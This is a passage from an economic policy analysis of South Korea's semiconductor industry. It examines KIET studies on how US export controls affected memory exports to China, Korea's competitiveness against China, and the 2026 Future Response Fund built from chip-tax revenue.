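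The rules themselves do not readily explain a fall of a third, because they did not restrict sales of ordinary memory, and BIS did not restrict HBM until after the study's data end. The controls could still have had an indirect effect. A Chinese company that cannot buy AI processors needs less memory to go with them, and some suppliers may have avoided sales that were legal but risky.

Kim and Cho also repeated the analysis without ECCNs, treating every chip as controlled. If the controls caused the fall, adding uncontrolled products should make the estimate smaller. The estimate shrinks for memory, from 32% to 25%, but grows from 14% to 15% for all semiconductors and from 23% to about 32% for other discrete components. Only 14% of exports of other discrete components carry a matched ECCN. Kim and Cho suggest that controls on one product may reduce demand for related products, but weak Chinese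 demand for Korean components in general would produce the same pattern.

The memory estimate also has a wide margin of error. It rests on seven customs codes and two destinations, and its standard error implies a range of 17% to 44%. Kim and Cho do not report whether memory exports to China also fell relative to other destinations during the 2019 memory slump, which their data cover. If exports did fall this way, the 2022 result would look more like part of the price cycle. The study is good evidence that Korea's memory trade with China weakened relative to its other trade, but it does not establish how much of that the controls caused.

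Japanese economists have found similar effects on third countries, though the timing sometimes differs. Kim and Cho took their method from a 2024 study by Kazunobu Hayakawa. They report that Hayakawa found a fall in Korean and Taiwanese exports of integrated circuits to China after the Huawei rule of August 2020, whereas their own study found a rise in memory exports and no significant change in chip exports overall. Hayakawa also found that American exports of chips and equipment to China fell after October 2022. Two other studies they cite found that the Huawei restrictions reduced Japanese exports, in one case exports of mobile phones and other wireless devices.

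### Why the industry ministry expected limited effects

Korea's industry ministry said in October 2023 that the new US rules would have a limited effect on Korean firms. It said the same of the HBM rule in December 2024. The ministry's 2023 view is consistent with Kim and Cho, who found no significant change in chip exports after that October. But they had only a few months of data for that period, so their estimate is compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 22% rise. Their study ends before the HBM rule.

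The ministry was also describing the effect on Korean firms as a whole, while Kim and Cho measured exports to China relative to exports elsewhere. Suppose Korea sells $72 of memory to China and $28 to other countries, and firms then move $10 of sales from China to the other countries. Sales to China fall 14% and sales elsewhere rise 36%, so sales to China fall 37% relative to sales elsewhere, even though total exports stay at $100. Real firms cannot redirect sales so easily in a slump, when buyers are scarce, but a large estimate for China can still be consistent with a small national loss.

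Later trade figures fit this reading, since Korea's total chip exports kept growing in 2025 despite the controls. Its trade surplus in all goods with China and Hong Kong shrank from $99.7 billion in 2018 to $19.6 billion in 2025, according to *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The HBM rule has probably cost Korean firms little during the shortage, because they can sell the chips China cannot buy to other customers. It would cost them more if supply caught up with demand.

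### How KIET's view of the controls changed

KIET's policy papers at first treated the controls as one side of a contest that was splitting supply chains. In *China's Bid for Supremacy in Chips and Batteries*, Cho Eun-kyo (2023) described how Washington expanded its chip sanctions and Beijing limited exports of key raw materials, a step she saw as more than retaliation. In *Korea in the Tech Crossfire*, Kim, Yang and Cho (2024) expected the two countries to separate faster in the most advanced chips, while Southeast Asia and India developed new supply chains for older chips. They thought Korea could profit by becoming a trusted hub between the blocs, with clusters of factories covering every stage of production.

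In 2025 KIET turned to a broader change in American trade policy. In *Trump 2.0 and the America First Trade Policy*, Kyung, Lee and Kim (2025) interpreted the president's demand for reciprocal trade as the end of the system built around the World Trade Organization. Their summary does not mention chips or export controls. In *Economic Security and Technological Sovereignty*, Jung and Lee (2025) advised Korea to use its own export controls in strategic sectors, so KIET's researchers do not object to such controls in principle. They also wanted ministries to coordinate better, since each has its own definition of a core or strategic technology.

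In *US vs. China, Round Two* (2026), Cho Eun-kyo argues that American export controls have become less effective. China is responding, she writes, by building its own chip ecosystem, using its huge market as leverage, applying AI across its manufacturing industries and trying to spread its industrial standards abroad. She concludes that Korea should diversify its suppliers and also make itself indispensable, so that larger economies treat it as a partner in designing technology as well as a supplier of parts.

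Cho's view is compatible with Kim and Cho Jaehan's results, because they measured the cost to Korea and she assesses the effect on China. If both are right, the controls reduced Korean firms' sales in China and also gave Chinese competitors a reason to replace those firms.

### Whether the controls still hold China back

Another KIET paper from 2026, Hong Lee's *The Paradox of Protectionist Industrial Policy*, turns Cho's point into a general claim in its subtitle, "How weaponizing supply spurs technological innovation in importing countries". The economist Jaya Wen has reached a similar conclusion about American policy. In *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, Blanding and Wen (2026) warn that restricting access to critical technologies can bring about the breakthroughs that sanctions are supposed to prevent.

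The mechanism is plausible because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy the best American machine has little reason to try an unproven domestic one. Once it loses that option, domestic toolmakers gain a customer and a factory in which to improve their machines. Samsung's and SK hynix's tests of Chinese equipment suggest that those toolmakers may even gain foreign customers because of the controls. But more research in China does not by itself mean that China is catching up, because its rivals keep improving too and can still buy the best inputs from anywhere.

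NAND flash offers the best evidence that China has closed a gap. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly agreed to license wafer-bonding patents from YMTC, China's leading NAND maker. YMTC makes the memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds them together. According to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026), China has now drafted a rule that would require a licence to export this technology and could block the deals. The draft also covers DRAM technology but not finished chips or solid-state drives. Korean firms could soon need China's permission to use these designs, in addition to US permission for their tools.

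YMTC introduced its bonding technique in 2018, four years before the October 2022 rules, so its success does not prove that controls cause innovation. It shows that China can lead in a branch of memory, and that American controls have not removed that lead.

The case for the controls is stronger in AI chips. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* lists restricted access to advanced semiconductors among China's main constraints in the AI race. HBM is harder for Chinese firms to make than NAND because it requires advanced DRAM and reliable stacking, and American rules restrict both HBM and the tools for making it. Kyung Hee-kwon forecast that three suppliers would have roughly equal shares of the HBM market, with almost nothing left for a Chinese firm. His estimate may not count Chinese-made HBM sold within China, but Korean firms already need an American licence to sell to those customers.

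## KIET's advice on chip strategy and what Seoul does with it

Several KIET studies have compared Korea's chip industry with its rivals' and found that Korea is very strong in memory and weak in most other parts of the business. Most of KIET's advice to the government starts from that imbalance.

### How KIET scores the chip industry

*The Semiconductor Sector by Value Chain Segment* (2022), by Kim Yang-paeng, combined market data with expert opinion and ranked Korea fifth of six. KIET gathered the opinions in a Delphi survey, in which specialists answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. *Bit by Bit* (2023), by Kyung Hee-kwon and Kim Sanghoon, ranked Korea sixth in the market for non-memory chips, which made up 76.1% of the $600 billion that the world spent on chips in 2022. The market shares below come from *Korea's Non-storage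 Semiconductor Market Share Was 3.3%* (2023), a press report on the same research.

| | Overall score out of 100 (2022 study) | Share of non-memory market in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96 | 54.5% |
| Taiwan | 79 | 10.3% |
| Japan | 78 | 9.2% |
| China | 74 | 6.5% |
| Korea | 71 | 3.3% |
| Europe | — | 11.8% |

Kim Pyeonghwa's *Memory-Centric Korean Semiconductor Industry* reports that Korea scored poorly even though it held the second-largest share of the world chip market. Both were possible because Korea's strength was mostly in memory. In 2022, Korean firms had 60.5% of the memory market but only 3.1% of the market for system semiconductors, according to KOTRA, the state trade promotion agency.

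The five countries with a published score rank in the same order in both columns, so the overall score seems to reflect mainly a country's strength outside memory. A different weighting could change Korea's position. If the experts gave Korea 95 for memory and 66 for each of five other segments, its plain average would be 71, but it would score about 80 if memory counted for half. The study's public summaries do not include the real weights or the scores for each stage, but they put the United States first in research and design, place Taiwan and Korea ahead in manufacturing, and describe system semiconductors as Korea's weakest segment.

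Kim also concluded that China had overtaken Korea since the 2020 rankings. A three-point gap in an expert survey is weak evidence for that, but later work supports the same conclusion.

### The 2026 comparison with China

In February 2026 KIET published a comparison of Korea and China in robots, electric vehicles, batteries and chips, based on expert surveys and focus groups. China had a clear overall lead in every industry except chips. Li and Chen report in *Without memory chips, Korea's semiconductor edge over China erodes, KIET warns* that the experts rated Korea higher in memory production, advanced foundry work, equipment and global sales networks. They rated China higher in chip research and development, services built around chips, and home market size. China was also ahead in AI chip design.

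Korea's advantage in equipment may be less secure than it looks. The English abstract says the advantage is in procuring equipment, and American export controls prevent Chinese factories from buying many of the tools that Korean factories can buy. Korea could lose this advantage without getting worse at making chips if Washington relaxed the controls or Chinese toolmakers caught up.

The comparison also led KIET to change its advice. In 2022 Kim had recommended a "super-gap" strategy for memory. In *A New China Strategy for South Korea's Advanced Industries* (2026), Cho Eun-kyo, Cho Chuel and two colleagues write that this strategy is no longer viable. They recommend "competitive cooperation", in which Korean firms would combine Chinese technology, production and data with their own ideas, and sell high-quality products to the United States and Europe. But their conclusion covers four industries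 together, and it fits batteries and electric vehicles better than memory, where Korea still leads.

Other evidence suggests that even the memory lead is shrinking. KIEP, the institute that studies international economic policy, concluded in *An Analysis of South Korea's Global Competitiveness in Memory and System Semiconductors* (2025) that Korea's competitiveness in memory peaked in 2018. By August 2026 Chinese firms were close to fourth place in DRAM and third in NAND, according to *Electric Vehicles Are Already Dominated by Chinese Models* (Kim and Kim, 2026). In a November 2025 survey answered by 200 large companies, respondents expected China to overtake Korea in all ten of its main export industries within five years, according to Asia Economy's *China to Overtake South Korea in All Top 10 Key Industries*.

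### Joining the American side

KIET advised the government in May 2022 to look favourably on joining a US-led chip alliance. Its researchers argued that Korea's strength in memory had so far let it avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. They expected governments and firms to reorganise the supply chain by about 2025, after which neutrality would be difficult. Park reports in *Industrial Research Institute "Semiconductor Supply Chain Restructuring"* that they admitted membership could halt chip exports to China, which took 60% of the total, but thought the halt would be temporary because other countries would buy the chips.

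This was the weakest step in the argument. Memory prices collapsed later that year, so Korean firms would have had to replace their largest market while buyers everywhere were cutting orders.

Seoul joined talks with Japan and Taiwan on the alliance, often called Chip 4. But the United States has relied mainly on its own licensing rules, which bind Korean factories whether or not Seoul agrees to them. KIET was right that staying neutral would become harder, but the sudden halt in exports to China did not happen.

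### Choosing which system semiconductors to support

Memory makers sell a few standard products in huge quantities, so a firm with large, efficient factories can win customers from its rivals. Non-memory chips come in thousands of designs for cars, phones, medical devices and other products. Kyung and Kim Sanghoon write that established companies dominate each part of this market and newcomers face extremely high barriers. Korean firms earn most of their non-memory revenue from consumer electronics, because Korean phone and television makers buy their chips.

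The two researchers therefore wanted the government to assess where Korean firms stood before spending public money, and then to invest under a single national strategy. Kim Yang-paeng gave more specific advice in 2022. He recommended that fabless companies, which design chips but do not make them, do joint research with the industries that would use their chips and build closer ties with Korean foundries.

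Korean customers alone may be too small a market. A designer that makes a chip for one Korean carmaker still has to sell it to foreign carmakers, which already have suppliers. KIET's approach could produce a few strong specialists, but is unlikely to make Korea as strong in non-memory chips as it is in memory.

### Working with Japan

*Partners in Chips* bases its case for cooperation with Japan on Japan's strength in areas where Korea is weak. Choi and colleagues identify three practical areas for cooperation: materials, parts and equipment; "back-end" work (the packaging and testing of finished chips); and system semiconductor design. HBM has made packaging more important.

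Politics is the main risk in cooperating with Japan. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on three materials that Korean chipmakers needed. Cooperation would make Korean factories more efficient in normal times, but it could leave them more exposed if relations soured again.

The idea dates back to at least 2023. Kim Yang-paeng proposed cooperation with Japan in next-generation chips, batteries and electric vehicles in a report that year commissioned by the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, according to Asia Economy's *'Political Risk' Must Not Affect Economy for Korea-Japan Private Cooperation*. Companies with business in Japan had helped to put the topic on KIET's agenda, though the lobby's interest does not make the proposal wrong.

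### Using the boom to reduce dependence on it

KIET's paper of 27 November 2026 on the $1 trillion export era contains its most detailed advice on the boom. It compares Korea with two countries whose exports passed $1 trillion earlier. China reached that level by producing and shipping far more goods after it joined the World Trade Organization. Germany's exports grew in dollar terms between 2002 and 2008 partly because the euro rose. KIET considers Korea closer to Germany because higher prices drove much of its growth, but these were memory chip prices, which can fall much faster than a currency.

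According to 배 (2026), in *산업연 “1조 달러 수출 유지위해 초과세수 비반도체에 투입해야”*, KIET recommends that the government:

- adopt a rule, in advance, that part of the extra corporate tax from the chip boom goes first to equipment and supply chains in other major industries;
- let state lenders automatically lend more to non-chip industries as chips' share of exports rises;
- support 19 non-chip products that each earned at least $100 million in exports in 2024 and are climbing the world rankings from between second and tenth place.

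The 19 products include tanks and armoured vehicles, forklifts and car drive axles. Support would end when a product ranked first in the world, and the government would review that support if the product did not rise within three years. These limits address the problem that industries often keep their subsidies long after the reason for them has gone. However, a world ranking is a poor measure of how much a product would cushion the economy. To offset the $100 billion that a 15% shortfall in chip prices would cost in 2027, the 19 products would each need to bring in more than $5 billion extra.

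KIET also wants the government to regularly publish indicators of chip dependence and price-led growth, and to issue a warning when they pass a set level, as 권 reports. The obvious indicator, chips' share of exports, would need careful handling because it would appear to improve when chip prices fell. On KIET's figures for 2026, a 30% fall in chip prices would reduce Korea's exports by about $155 billion and the chip share from 44.5% to 36%. If state lenders followed the indicator mechanically, they would lend less to other industries during a chip slump, when those industries might need credit most. A rule that raised lending in a boom but did not cut it in a slump would avoid this.

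### The case for staying with memory

Korea earns more from memory than it could plausibly earn from anything else. Even Kwon Nam-hoon, KIET's president, says it is hard to find another industry in which Korea can beat China head-on, and that chips also have value for economic security. He said this two days after the $1 trillion paper came out, in an interview in 박 (2026), *제2의 반도체는 없다… 산업마다 고부가 상품 키워내야*. Cho Eun-kyo advises Korea to become a co-designer of other countries' technology. That also depends on having something those countries cannot easily replace, which at present is mainly memory.

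Kim argued in 2022 that memory makers must keep investing ahead of demand to hold their lead. Chinese firms are catching up. Money spent on other industries could also be wasted. According to 황, KIET expects car exports to fall in 2027 because Korean carmakers are producing more in the United States and facing tougher Chinese competition. Subsidies for factories in Korea would do little to address either problem.

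The risk of a slump may also look manageable. In September 2026 the Bank of Korea estimated that a marked slowdown in AI investment would cut economic growth in 2027 by only 0.4 percentage points, and that chip export volumes would still rise by about 10% (양, 2026, *반도체 호황 꺾여도 1조달러 가능할까*). But its harsher test in November, which included a steep fall in memory prices, showed larger losses in 2028.

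Kwon wants Korea's existing industries to move into profitable niches, make less and earn more on each sale, while keeping their core functions in Korea. He advises against looking for a "second semiconductor". He compares the boom to a customer who suddenly pays 300 won for something that used to sell for 100, and warns that such a customer can leave just as suddenly. His central estimate is that the boom will last about two more years, though he does not rule out a sharp weakening from the second half of 2027.

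He also sees two dangers in relying on chips for half of a country's exports. One is "Dutch disease", in which a booming industry draws money and workers away from the others. The other is that the economy could suffer if the chip industry declines, as Finland's did when its phone maker Nokia declined. Earlier chip slumps hurt less because other manufacturers were on different cycles and kept exporting.

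KIET proposes that the government spend on other industries part of the tax that Samsung and SK hynix have already paid. The government could otherwise save that money, spend it on AI chips, use it to repay debt or give it to citizens. The case for memory is a strong objection to restraining the two companies, but KIET does not propose that, and they can pay for new memory factories out of record profits. The spending therefore need not weaken Korea's lead in memory, though the government could still waste the money.

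### How the tax windfall became a fund

The government was considering how to use the extra tax revenue long before KIET published its paper. By mid-June 2026 it expected that year's tax revenue to be about 15 trillion won higher than it had forecast two months earlier, and was considering new funds to invest the surplus (송, *반도체·증시 훈풍에 올해 초과세수 15조 전망*, 2026). On 5 July the ruling Democratic Party, the government and the presidential office agreed to create a Future Response Fund (미래대응기금). They planned to spend it on new sources of growth, including three "mega-projects" that the government favours (Segye Ilbo, *당정 “반도체 추가세수로 미래대응기금 신설”*, 2026).

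In August the government and the ruling party presented a fund of more than 100 trillion won for large investments in AI chips and other advanced industries, alongside a budget of over 800 trillion won, according to Financial News. Critics feared that the fund would become a permanent supplementary budget outside the National Assembly's control, and some wanted the government to repay debt first, as 권 (2026) reports in *반도체 세수로 100조+α… “재정 저수지” vs “정부 쌈짓돈”*. By September the planned fund had grown to at least 162 trillion won. Segye Ilbo reported broad agreement that the government should set the money aside in some form, and a proposal to require the Assembly's approval for any major change in the fund's purpose.

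KIET published its recommendation in late November, nearly five months after the July agreement. Six days earlier, Kim Hyun-tae of the Korea Institute of Finance had also suggested spending the money on other industries, for similar reasons.

Three days after KIET's paper, a post on X by Democratic Party leader Kim Min-seok revived a debate about returning the extra revenue to citizens as a "national bonus", according to the Electronic Times. Opponents wanted to invest the money or strengthen public finances instead.

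*201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) reports that the fund's size was settled in early December at 201.5 trillion won, or about $150 billion. The government will use the fund's reserves to cover a 4.1 trillion won increase in the 2027 budget, added during the Assembly's review. That is only 2% of the fund, but it shows why KIET wanted a spending rule in advance. Without one, the government can easily spend the money on whatever it needs that year.

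There is no sign so far that the government has adopted KIET's rule for non-chip industries, its loan formula or its warning system. The paper came out only days before the fund's size was set, so this does not yet mean the government has rejected the proposals.

### Tracing the other recommendations

In May 2022, KIET researchers urged the government to offer chipmakers financial help or tax breaks at least as generous as those in rival countries. The government issued a chip strategy later that year and announced larger tax credits in January 2023, according to a survey of chip policies by researchers at ETRI, a government electronics institute. In February 2025, the Assembly expanded the tax breaks again through an amendment known as the K-Chips Act (Samil PwC, *K-반도체, AI에서찾는도약기회*, 2025).

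The outcome matches KIET's advice, but the American, Japanese and European governments were also subsidising chip factories, which gave Seoul a reason to act even without that advice.

Cooperation with Japan has also moved forward. In *Japan's Semiconductor Supply Chain Structure and Its Implications for South Korea* (2026), KIEP's Kim Gyu-Pan proposed joint purchasing of materials and joint work on packaging and AI chips. Ji (2026) reports in *Korea, Japan discuss chip, AI cooperation in economic security dialogue* that officials from the two countries discussed chips, AI and supply chains at their fifth economic security dialogue in September 2026. The two governments therefore had a channel for such talks before KIET's paper appeared.

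The table sorts these cases by the evidence for KIET's influence. "Documented use" would mean that an official text cites KIET or that the government commissioned the work. "Participation" means that KIET staff took part in the policy discussion, and "agreement" means only that the policy resembles the advice.

| KIET's advice | What followed | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a US-led alliance (2022) | Seoul joined talks | Agreement |
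| Match rivals' support for chipmakers (2022) | Larger tax credits in 2023 and 2025 | Agreement |
| Strengthen every stage of chipmaking (2022) | Regional plans for packaging, power chips and materials | Agreement |
| Cooperate with Japan (2026) | Government talks on chips and AI | Agreement, with limited participation |
| Reserve tax revenue for other industries (2026) | A fund agreed before KIET's paper | Partial agreement |
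| Publish warning indicators (2026) | Nothing known | None |

KIET's participation in chip policy is modest. In May, 파이낸셜뉴스 (2026) reported on plans for the world's largest chip cluster by 2047, with about 700 trillion won of private investment, and for regional centres in Gwangju, Busan and Gumi. The same article quotes KIET's Kim Yang-paeng in support of cooperation with Japan. The quote shows that a KIET researcher took part in the public discussion, but not that KIET took part in the officials' decision.

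None of the six cases qualifies as documented use of KIET's advice. But the evidence comes mostly from newspapers and research papers, and does not include Assembly minutes, the industry ministry's planning documents or the 2026 chip law. Any of these might cite KIET, so its influence could be greater than the table suggests.

### Whether KIET leads or follows

In most of these cases the government had already chosen a direction when KIET published its advice. In a 2022 study, Kim Yang-paeng asked for more detailed plans while the government was looking for ways to strengthen the whole chip industry. Kyung and Kim Sanghoon wrote in 2023 that the government was about to spend heavily on non-memory chips, and advised it to spend carefully. In 2026 KIET wanted rules for a windfall that the government had already decided to invest. Its researchers advise more often on how to carry out a policy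 than on whether to have it.

Publication dates are an imperfect guide to KIET's influence, because officials may consult its researchers privately before a report comes out. KIET may have moved first with its alliance advice, which appeared in May 2022, days before President Yoon Suk-yeol took office and moved Korea closer to Washington. But a change in policy already looked likely by then, so KIET may have anticipated the change rather than influenced it.

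KIET's staff sometimes disagree with the government. Kim Hanhin and Cho Jaehan estimated a large relative fall in memory exports to China after the 2022 controls, whereas the industry ministry expected later rounds of controls to have limited effects. Kwon called Korea's dependence on chips unhealthy ten days after the country celebrated its first $1 trillion in exports. A binding rule for the chip windfall would also reduce the freedom of the government that funds KIET. These disagreements are about the size of a risk or the design of a policy, and none is open opposition to a major government programme.
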